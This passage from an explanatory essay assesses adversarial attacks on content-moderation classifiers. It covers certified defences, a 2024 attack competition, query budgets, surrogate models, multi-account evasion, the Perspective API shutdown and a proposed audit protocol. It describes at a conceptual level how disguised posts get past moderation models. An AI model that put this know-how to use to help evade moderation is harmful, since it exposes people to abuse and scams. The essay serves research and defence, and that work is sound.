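Those copies are identical to the matching copies of the original post, so their votes are the same. Only the other 19% of votes can change, so the vote share for "insult" can drop by at most about 0.19. If that share was above about 0.69 on the original post, "insult" still has a majority. This is true whichever two words the attacker alters, however many queries they make, and even if they have the whole model.

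A platform receives only the altered post, but the proof also covers the original, because reversing the changes takes no more changes than making them. If the platform certifies that changing up to two words would not alter the decision "no insult", the post cannot have been made by changing two words in a post that the classifier would have labelled an insult. The certificate doesn't show that the decision is correct, because the classifier can be wrong about every version of the post.

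Zeng and colleagues use a less strict condition. They multiply the 0.19 by β, which is the share of the copies containing an altered word that had voted for the original label. They estimate β by averaging over randomly chosen words. But an attacker would choose the words that matter most, for which β could be close to 1, so the stricter calculation above is safer.

### Sampling error and the cost in accuracy

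A 20-word post has only 190 possible pairs of words to keep, so a program can test them all. Longer texts have far too many combinations, so RanMASK samples 5,000 masked copies and calculates a lower limit for the true vote share at 95% confidence. If the classifier labels 70% of the sampled copies "insult", the lower limit is about 68.9%, just below the example's threshold (69.5% before rounding). The program therefore cannot certify the decision, but it could if the share were 71%. Running a classifier thousands of times per post would be expensive for a large platform.

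Masking also removes information. On news topics, accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden to 91.1% with 90% hidden, but the heavier masking certified at least half the texts against any change to five words. On film reviews, hiding 80% of the words gave the same guarantee for two words but cut accuracy to 81.4%, from 92.4% with light masking. With 90% hidden, accuracy was 49.6%, no better than guessing. The opinion in a short review may depend on one or two words, while many words in a news article point to its topic.

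Insults are more like reviews. If "clueless" and "muppet" are the only insulting words in a 20-word post and each copy keeps two words, fewer than one copy in five contains either. Most copies look harmless, so the vote is likely to miss the insult. Keeping more words doesn't solve the problem. To certify the post against even one altered word, the program has to hide more than half the words in each copy, so any single insulting word is missing from most copies.

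A better design could not remove this conflict, because the proof covers every one-word replacement, including those that change the correct label. If "muppet" is replaced with "plumber", for example, a good classifier should change its decision. A post whose offence depends on one word therefore shouldn't get a certificate.

The earlier *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this problem by certifying only against synonyms. But the defender then has to know which synonyms the attacker will use, and BERT-ATTACK generates its list of substitutes during the attack.

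### Adding and deleting words

Masking certificates compare texts of the same length, so they don't cover a post to which an attacker has added even a single word, such as "love". *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) solved this by deleting random words instead of masking them. Deletion can reduce the original post and a longer altered version to the same few words, so the proof covers insertions, deletions and replacements.

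They tested the method on spam e-mails, unreliable news and standard datasets. The last column gives the number of word edits against which the method certified a correct decision for at least half the texts.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
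| Spam e-mails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

For spam, the certified accuracy at six edits is therefore at least 50%, and the defence lowers accuracy on unaltered e-mails by only 0.2 points. Because the program deletes 90% of the words, the formula can't certify more than six edits, even if every copy gets the same vote.

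Six edits would have covered some known attacks. At the rates in the fake-news tests, BERT-ATTACK would change about three words in a 270-word article, but TextFooler would change about 32.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. Compared with earlier certified methods, this raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. Texts shorter than average for their dataset keep the fixed deletion rate, so short posts gain little. *Text-CRS* also covers insertion, deletion and changes of order, but it measures changes in the numbers that represent the words. According to *CERT-ED*, converting *Text-CRS*'s results into numbers of word edits gives no protection for texts longer than two words.

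*CluCERT* (2025) extends certification to large language models with similar voting, replacing masked words with words of similar meaning. Random replacements can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), corrupting text at a rate of 25% cut the accuracy of a classifier for text and images from 100% to 32%. When the method corrupted only words added at the end, accuracy was 95%, but the guarantee covered only attacks that add words there.

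### Why voting can look stronger than it is

Voting can also make a classifier seem more robust than the proof guarantees. Under TextFooler, which can change more words than the proof covers, RanMASK's accuracy on news topics was 55.1%, compared with 15.8% for ordinary RoBERTa. Part of the gain comes from hiding the score. If nearly every copy votes the same way, a small change to the text leaves the result unchanged, so a greedy search has no basis for choosing which word to change next.

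Zeng and colleagues showed this effect by averaging the classifier's raw outputs instead of counting votes. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler fell from 78.6% to 26.1%. The accuracy of a version of RanMASK that hid only 5% of the words fell from 68.6% to 13.2%, although with so little masking it can certify almost no changes. Attacks that use only the classifier's decisions don't depend on small changes in the score, so they may get past the vote more easily. The researchers therefore recommend averaging when testing a defence, even though voting is probably better in real use.

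### Do guarantees address the real threat?

The table shows how different changes to a text affect a certificate. The masking certificate allows two changed words, and the deletion certificate allows six edits.

| Change | Masking certificate | Deletion certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Two misspelled words | Covered | Covered |
| "love" added at the end | Not covered | Covered, as one edit |
| A complete rewrite | Not covered | Not covered, unless it takes six edits or fewer |
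| One new code word | Covered | Covered |
| An eight-word comment added to a thread | Not covered | Not covered |

The entry for code words makes certificates look more protective than they are. Replacing "suicide" with "unalive" is a single edit, but a post that breaks a rule only because it contains "suicide" is unlikely to have a certificate. Posts written entirely in a community's slang may be many edits away from anything the classifier recognises. A certificate for a post's text also doesn't cover shares by other accounts or planted evidence, because these don't change the post.

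One can therefore object that guarantees based on counting edits miss the main threat, which is attacks that preserve meaning. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that the edit count is only a "syntactic surrogate" for such attacks. An attacker can replace every word of an insult and keep its meaning, even though changing just two words can be enough to reverse a claim. Language models like those in EvoHarmBench have made such rewrites easy to produce.

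*Text-CRS* argues that provable guarantees are a promising way to win the arms race against unseen and adaptive attacks. This is right within the certified limit, where an attacker with a surrogate model, a million queries or a better search program still cannot find a successful change because none exists. Developers don't have to retrain after each new synonym attack, and attackers have to make larger changes.

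How much a guarantee helps depends on the text. A spammer who wants to keep a link and a sales pitch may find a large rewrite inconvenient, and the spam filter in *CERT-ED* lost almost no accuracy. A guarantee can therefore be worth the extra computation for long, repetitive texts such as spam. For a short insult, it usually covers changes to too few words or makes the classifier miss the insult. A platform would get more from training on varied examples written by people, including harmless ones that use the same words.

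## Does a successful attack in the laboratory show that a platform is exposed?

With unlimited queries, BERT-ATTACK flipped 90% of decisions on hyperpartisan news. It is tempting to conclude that nine in ten such articles could get past a social network's moderation, but that takes four premises:

1. The altered text still does its harm.
2. A real attacker could afford the search.
3. The classifier in the test resembles the one the platform uses.
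4. Getting past the classifier is enough.

If any of them fails, the attack may still reveal a weakness, but the 90% no longer describes the platform.

### Does the altered text still do its harm?

InCrediblAE, a research competition in 2024, tested this premise. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe how six teams attacked classifiers for BODEGA's four tasks and for tweets about COVID-19. Each task had three classifiers: a BiLSTM, BERT, and a RoBERTa model trained on adversarial examples from BERT-ATTACK. The teams got access to the RoBERTa model only a week before the deadline.

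The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score. Then 12 people, half of them organisers and half participants, judged whether 100 successful examples from each team had kept the original meaning. All 600 examples were attacks on RoBERTa in the claim-checking task, chosen because small changes matter most in claims. The table gives the average score for the whole competition, followed by three results for those claims.

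| Team and method | Average BODEGA score | Decisions flipped | Similarity of meaning (BLEURT) | Meaning kept, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact: replaces and inserts words | 0.75 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners: beam search over word changes | 0.71 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% |
| TurQUaz: lookalike characters and split words | 0.49 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri: replaces words | 0.48 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% |
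| MMU_NLP: lookalikes and word replacement | 0.38 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% |
| SINAI: lookalikes | 0.35 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% |

The teams TextTrojaners and SINAI got almost the same similarity score on BLEURT, an automatic metric, but people judged that only 7% of TextTrojaners' texts had kept their meaning, compared with 99% of SINAI's. Changing a year or place name barely lowers the BLEURT score, even though it changes the claim. TextTrojaners also chose words that fitted the sentence without comparing them with the words they replaced.

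Multiplying the share of flipped decisions by the share of altered texts that kept their meaning gives a more realistic success rate. It is 65% for MMU_NLP, 62% for TurQUaz and 50% for SINAI, but only 14% for Palöri, 11% for OpenFact and 7% for TextTrojaners. The two lowest rates belong to the top two teams in the official ranking.

These rates are rough, since the judges agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Claims are also the hardest texts to alter without changing their meaning. In the hand check of BODEGA's best examples, which included long articles, 82.5% deserved their original label. A changed meaning also doesn't always remove the harm. Changing "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica" to "only sold records in Barbados" leaves the claim just as false. For lookalikes, the error may go the other way, because readers may distrust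 a message with oddly shaped letters, as Przybyła and colleagues point out. The competition didn't measure this.

The three most faithful entries all used lookalikes or split words. A platform can reverse many of those changes by cleaning the text, and the organisers don't mention doing so before running their classifiers. The entries that relied on replacing words would have survived cleaning, but they mostly changed what the claim said. The first premise is therefore weak for automated attacks on claims. It is much stronger for disguises that people write themselves, such as the posts in EvoHarmBench, which other users understood well enough to report.

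### Could a real attacker afford the search?

Most attack programs need the classifier's score, but a user normally sees only a decision, such as "rejected". Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement in TREPAT so that platforms could use the program to test their own classifiers but attackers couldn't run it directly against a live service.

Attackers are also limited in how many attempts they can make. Platforms don't disclose how many posts they allow, but the researchers estimate 10 to 100 a day. The estimate is rough because it relies on help pages from Simplified and Buffer, two tools for scheduling posts. A platform might suspend an account for repeated violations long before it reached the daily limit. The next table shows how long one account would need to attack a single text if every query were a post.

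| Attack | Queries per text | At 100 posts a day | At 10 posts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| XARELLO, claims, after adaptation | 8 | Under a day | Under a day |
| SINAI, claims | 43 | Under a day | 4 days |
| TurQUaz, claims | 91 | Under a day | 9 days |
| TextFooler, hate speech, against Perspective | 329 | 3 days | 33 days |
| TextTrojaners, claims | 499 | 5 days | 50 days |
| TextTrojaners, rumour threads | 15,458 | 155 days | Over 4 years |

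XARELLO's eight queries don't include those made in its adaptation phase, which for claims would take one account between 9 and 44 years at 100 posts a day. All the programs in the table also had access to the classifier's scores, and would probably need more attempts if they saw only its decisions.

An organised attacker can get round these limits by using more accounts. Fifty accounts could make 500 to 5,000 posts a day, which cuts the search on a rumour thread to between 3 and 31 days. But fifty accounts posting thousands of versions of the same text create a pattern that a platform can look for.

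An attack is harder to detect once the attacker has a private copy of the classifier. Training the surrogates in HateBench took about 5,800 of the classifier's answers, or just over a day's posts from fifty accounts at the upper limit. After that, each text needed only one submission to the real classifier, and between 21% and 50% got through. If a platform uses a model that anyone can download, the attacker doesn't need those answers.

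Language models have also made the number of queries allowed less important. Dynamic Deceptor, which uses only the classifier's decisions, makes at most eight revisions, few enough for any of these daily limits, although many of its rewrites softened the original. Query limits are therefore a good defence against a lone user running TextFooler, but a much weaker one against someone who has many accounts or who has a language model write a few good versions.

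### Is the tested classifier like the deployed one?

For years, Perspective was the closest researchers could get to a deployed classifier. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the *New York Times* used it in their comment systems. An attack on Perspective was therefore an attack on a real moderation tool, but it didn't show that the same attack would work on Facebook or TikTok, which have their own models.

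Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service. After that, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to repeat measurements made with it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective: 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, 29 used it to filter training data and 18 critiqued it.

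Repeating them was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a full list of changes or letting users choose a version. *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of text openings for testing language models, shows how much retraining could change the scores. When it came out, about 22,000 of the prompts scored above 0.5 for toxicity. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) scored the same prompts again in February 2023. About 10,000 had dropped from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts.

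Retraining a model between two tests can change its scores in a way that looks like a successful attack. Suppose a comment scored 0.62 in 2020 and a misspelled version scored 0.45 in 2023 (invented figures). The misspelling may have had no effect, because the original might also have scored 0.45 by then. Researchers have to submit both versions to the same model, ideally on the same day. Text length can also distort the results. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention, so scores for long comments could depend on where the insult appeared.

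Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The scores preserve a baseline for the original texts, but they can't be used to test a new attack, because scoring an altered text requires a working model. OpenAI's moderation service is an obvious replacement for Perspective, but its "latest" version can also change without notice. The researchers found no available classifier that had both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures.

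The choice of languages limits the evidence further. BODEGA and TREPAT use English and EvoHarmBench uses Chinese, while Meta wants its new systems to cover the languages of 98% of people online. Perspective did not treat its 18 languages equally. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so someone writing in Hindi could have used that word without disguising it. But according to *Toxic Bias* (2023), Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. An insult in German might therefore need more changes to get through, but Perspective would also flag harmless German posts more often.

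Various attacks have worked on recurrent networks, BERT, Gemma and the leading language models of 2026, so a platform's own model is probably vulnerable to at least one of them. But each success rate was measured on one version of one model in one language, and the rate on the platform could be much higher or lower.

### Is getting past the classifier enough?

A post that the classifier accepts can still meet other barriers:

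| Barrier | How it can stop a disguised post | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Account signals | A new account that sends the same link to hundreds of people looks like spam whatever the words are | An old account with a clean record raises no suspicion |
| User reports | Readers understand the disguise and report the post | Sympathetic readers don't report it, and others see it first |
| Reduced reach | The platform shows a doubtful post to fewer people | The person insulted may still see it |
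| Human review | A reviewer understands a code word the classifier missed | Nobody sends the post to a reviewer |

There is little published evidence of how well these barriers work. EvoHarmBench offers some, because all of its original posts came from user reports. But it contains no posts that escaped detection and went unreported, so it can't show whether users report most of the posts that escape or only one in a thousand. Jian and colleagues also don't say how many people had seen each post before it was reported.

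How much fast removal helps depends on the harm. A scam that is reported and removed within an hour may reach only a few victims. An insult sent to a neighbour does its harm as soon as the neighbour reads it, even if the platform removes it a minute later.

The barriers can also share a weakness. At Meta, language models have reportedly taken over about half of human review requests. If a user reports a disguised insult that the classifier missed, a similar language model handling the report may make the same mistake. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates, which assumes they fail independently, would then make the platform look safer than it is. Suppose the classifier and the second check each miss 40% of disguised posts. Multiplying the rates suggests that 16% get through, but if both checks use the same model and the same input, the actual figure is 40%.

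Large platforms in the EU must publish annual risk assessments and independent audits of their safeguards. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". They would be a sensible place to publish how many disguised posts each barrier stops and how long the rest stay up. Without such figures, we can only say that the fourth premise is plausible for a quick insult and doubtful for a long spam campaign, which gives the platform more account activity to analyse.

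### Does passing a fixed test show robustness?

Inferring that a platform is safe from attack because its classifier passed a fixed test is even less justified. Vidgen and colleagues' final model scored 95% on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test cases, yet people still fooled it with more than a quarter of the texts they wrote for that purpose. A fixed test covers only cases its developers thought of, and attackers can look for others.

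Even a perfect test score wouldn't rule out a successful attack. If a classifier made no mistakes on 3,728 randomly chosen texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.08% (3/3,728, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). With ten possible substitutes for each word, a six-word post has almost 1.8 million versions. If 0.08% of those fooled the classifier, an attacker would have about 1,400 to find. Many would be nonsense, but the attacker needs only one that works. HateCheck isn't a random sample, so the 0.08% limit doesn't strictly apply to a perfect score on it.

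Jian and colleagues say that fixed tests such as HateCheck can't measure how well a moderator handles an attacker who keeps revising. In their own test, twelve rounds of rewriting more than doubled the share of posts that got past the leading models.

Fixed tests are still useful for finding faults. A classifier that fails HateCheck has a definite weakness that its developers can fix, and running the same cases after every update shows whether an old fault has returned. However, passing the tests does not prove that the classifier would withstand an attacker.

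### What stricter rules cost

A platform could make its classifier harder to evade by flagging more posts. Suppose it handles a million posts, of which 10,000 break a rule. A stricter classifier detects 90% of the rule-breaking posts instead of 80%, but it also flags 2% of the harmless posts instead of 1%.

| | Current classifier | Stricter classifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts caught | 8,000 | 9,000 | +1,000 |
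| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 9,900 | 19,800 | +9,900 |
| Share of flagged posts that break a rule | 45% | 31% | −14 points |

The platform wrongly flags almost ten more harmless posts for every extra violation it catches, because the one-point rise in the false-alarm rate applies to 99 times as many posts as the ten-point gain in detection. To keep that ratio at one to one, the false-alarm rate could rise by only about 0.1 points.

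The trade-off is even less favourable for a defence that helps only with disguised posts. If 1,000 of the 10,000 violations are disguised, raising detection among them from 20% to 90% catches 700 more. If the defence also raises the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points, it flags 990 more harmless posts. The trade-off also depends on how common violations are. If 10% of the million posts broke a rule, the first change would catch 10,000 more violations and cause 9,000 more false alarms.

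A missed violation can be worse than a false alarm. A platform may accept delaying ten jokes to stop one serious threat, especially if a person checks each flagged post before removing it. But reviewers must then check 10,900 more posts per million.

### Why researchers don't test live platforms

The most direct way to settle all four premises would be to post disguised violations on a real platform and count how many stay up. In the TREPAT paper, Przybyła and colleagues reject this because it could cause significant harm. A successful test would put more misinformation in front of real users. They add that such attacks would break the services' terms and be illegal in most countries. They cite no law, so researchers would need legal advice for their own country, but the ethical objection applies everywhere. Posting only to the researchers' own accounts would reduce the harm, though it could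 still break the terms and put false examples into a platform's training data.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers another way in. Article 40 gives researchers who study systemic risks two routes to data from very large platforms, meaning those that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Reddit joined the list in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Ireland's media regulator explains the routes in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*:

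| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Data the platform holds privately, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Where to apply | The platform | A national regulator |
| What researchers can get | Public posts, for example | Specified data that are necessary for the research |
| Must belong to a research organisation | No | Yes |

The first route, access to public data, has become somewhat clearer since the European Commission ruled against X. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission found that charging for access can unlawfully restrict research, and that a platform can't refuse researchers only because they don't belong to an institution. But public data leave out posts that the classifier blocked, which is a serious gap for this purpose. Earlier research discussed in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) also found that the data researchers receive differ from what ordinary users see.

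The second route could fill that gap. Its detailed rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), took effect on 29 October 2025. Under these rules, researchers can request, among other things, data on moderation systems, records of changes to those systems and archives of moderated posts. With such records, a researcher could find out which version of a classifier processed a post and perhaps how long a disguised post stayed up. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, but a regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment. The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a request.

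This route has produced little so far. According to the European Commission, national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. None had been approved by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller also called the platforms' catalogues of available data superficial, which makes it hard to know what to ask for. Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose own request failed, offer advice to others in *If at first you don't succeed*.

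Even an approved application may not allow a researcher to test an attack. The Commission's examples concern data that platforms already hold, and none involves running new texts through a classifier. A researcher could use such data to study past evasion but would still need the platform's cooperation to try a new attack.

### A realistic test

With that cooperation, a test could work on a private copy of the moderation system, so that no harmful post reaches the public. The sample sizes and limits below are suggestions:

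1. **Fix the system and the rule.** The platform copies the current classifier, its threshold and any text cleaning, and records the version. The testers write down which rule they are testing and in which languages.
2. **Collect real posts.** For each language, they take 1,000 violations that the classifier catches and 10,000 harmless posts. Some of the harmless posts should use slang, code words and odd spellings. With 10,000 posts, a rise in false alarms from 1% to 2% means 100 more errors. With only 100 posts it would mean one.
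3. **Measure ordinary mistakes.** A separate random sample of violations shows how many the classifier misses without any disguise.
4. **Give attackers realistic information.** They see decisions but no scores or reasons. One group gets 10 attempts per text and another gets 100. A third controls 50 simulated accounts and may train a surrogate, but every query used in preparation counts.
5. **Use different attackers.** They include programs that change characters and words, a language model that rarely refuses, and people who speak the language well. If the platform adds a defence, the attackers get another chance to adapt to it.
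6. **Check the harm.** Annotators who haven't seen the originals read each successful text with its thread and decide whether it breaks the rule. Other readers say what they think it means.
7. **Test the other barriers.** The platform runs its account checks on simulated accounts. It uses past cases to estimate how many similar posts users reported, how long that took and how many people had already seen them.
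8. **Publish both kinds of error.** The report gives results for each language and budget, along with the false alarms. Testers repeat the work after every major update.

Suppose attackers who are allowed 100 attempts per post get 300 of the 1,000 violating posts past the classifier, and annotators find that 200 of the 300 still break the rule. The success rate is 20%, because the other 100 posts no longer break the rule. If account checks stop 50 of the 200, the remaining 150, or 15% of the original posts, would appear on the platform. User reports might later lead to the removal of another 80, but the platform should count those separately, because people have already seen them.

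A platform could run most of this test now, without a new law. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if the platform didn't choose which findings to publish. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that independent auditors check any future toxicity tool, and that a public record show each fault they find and what the developers did about it. The same arrangement would also suit a platform's moderation system.
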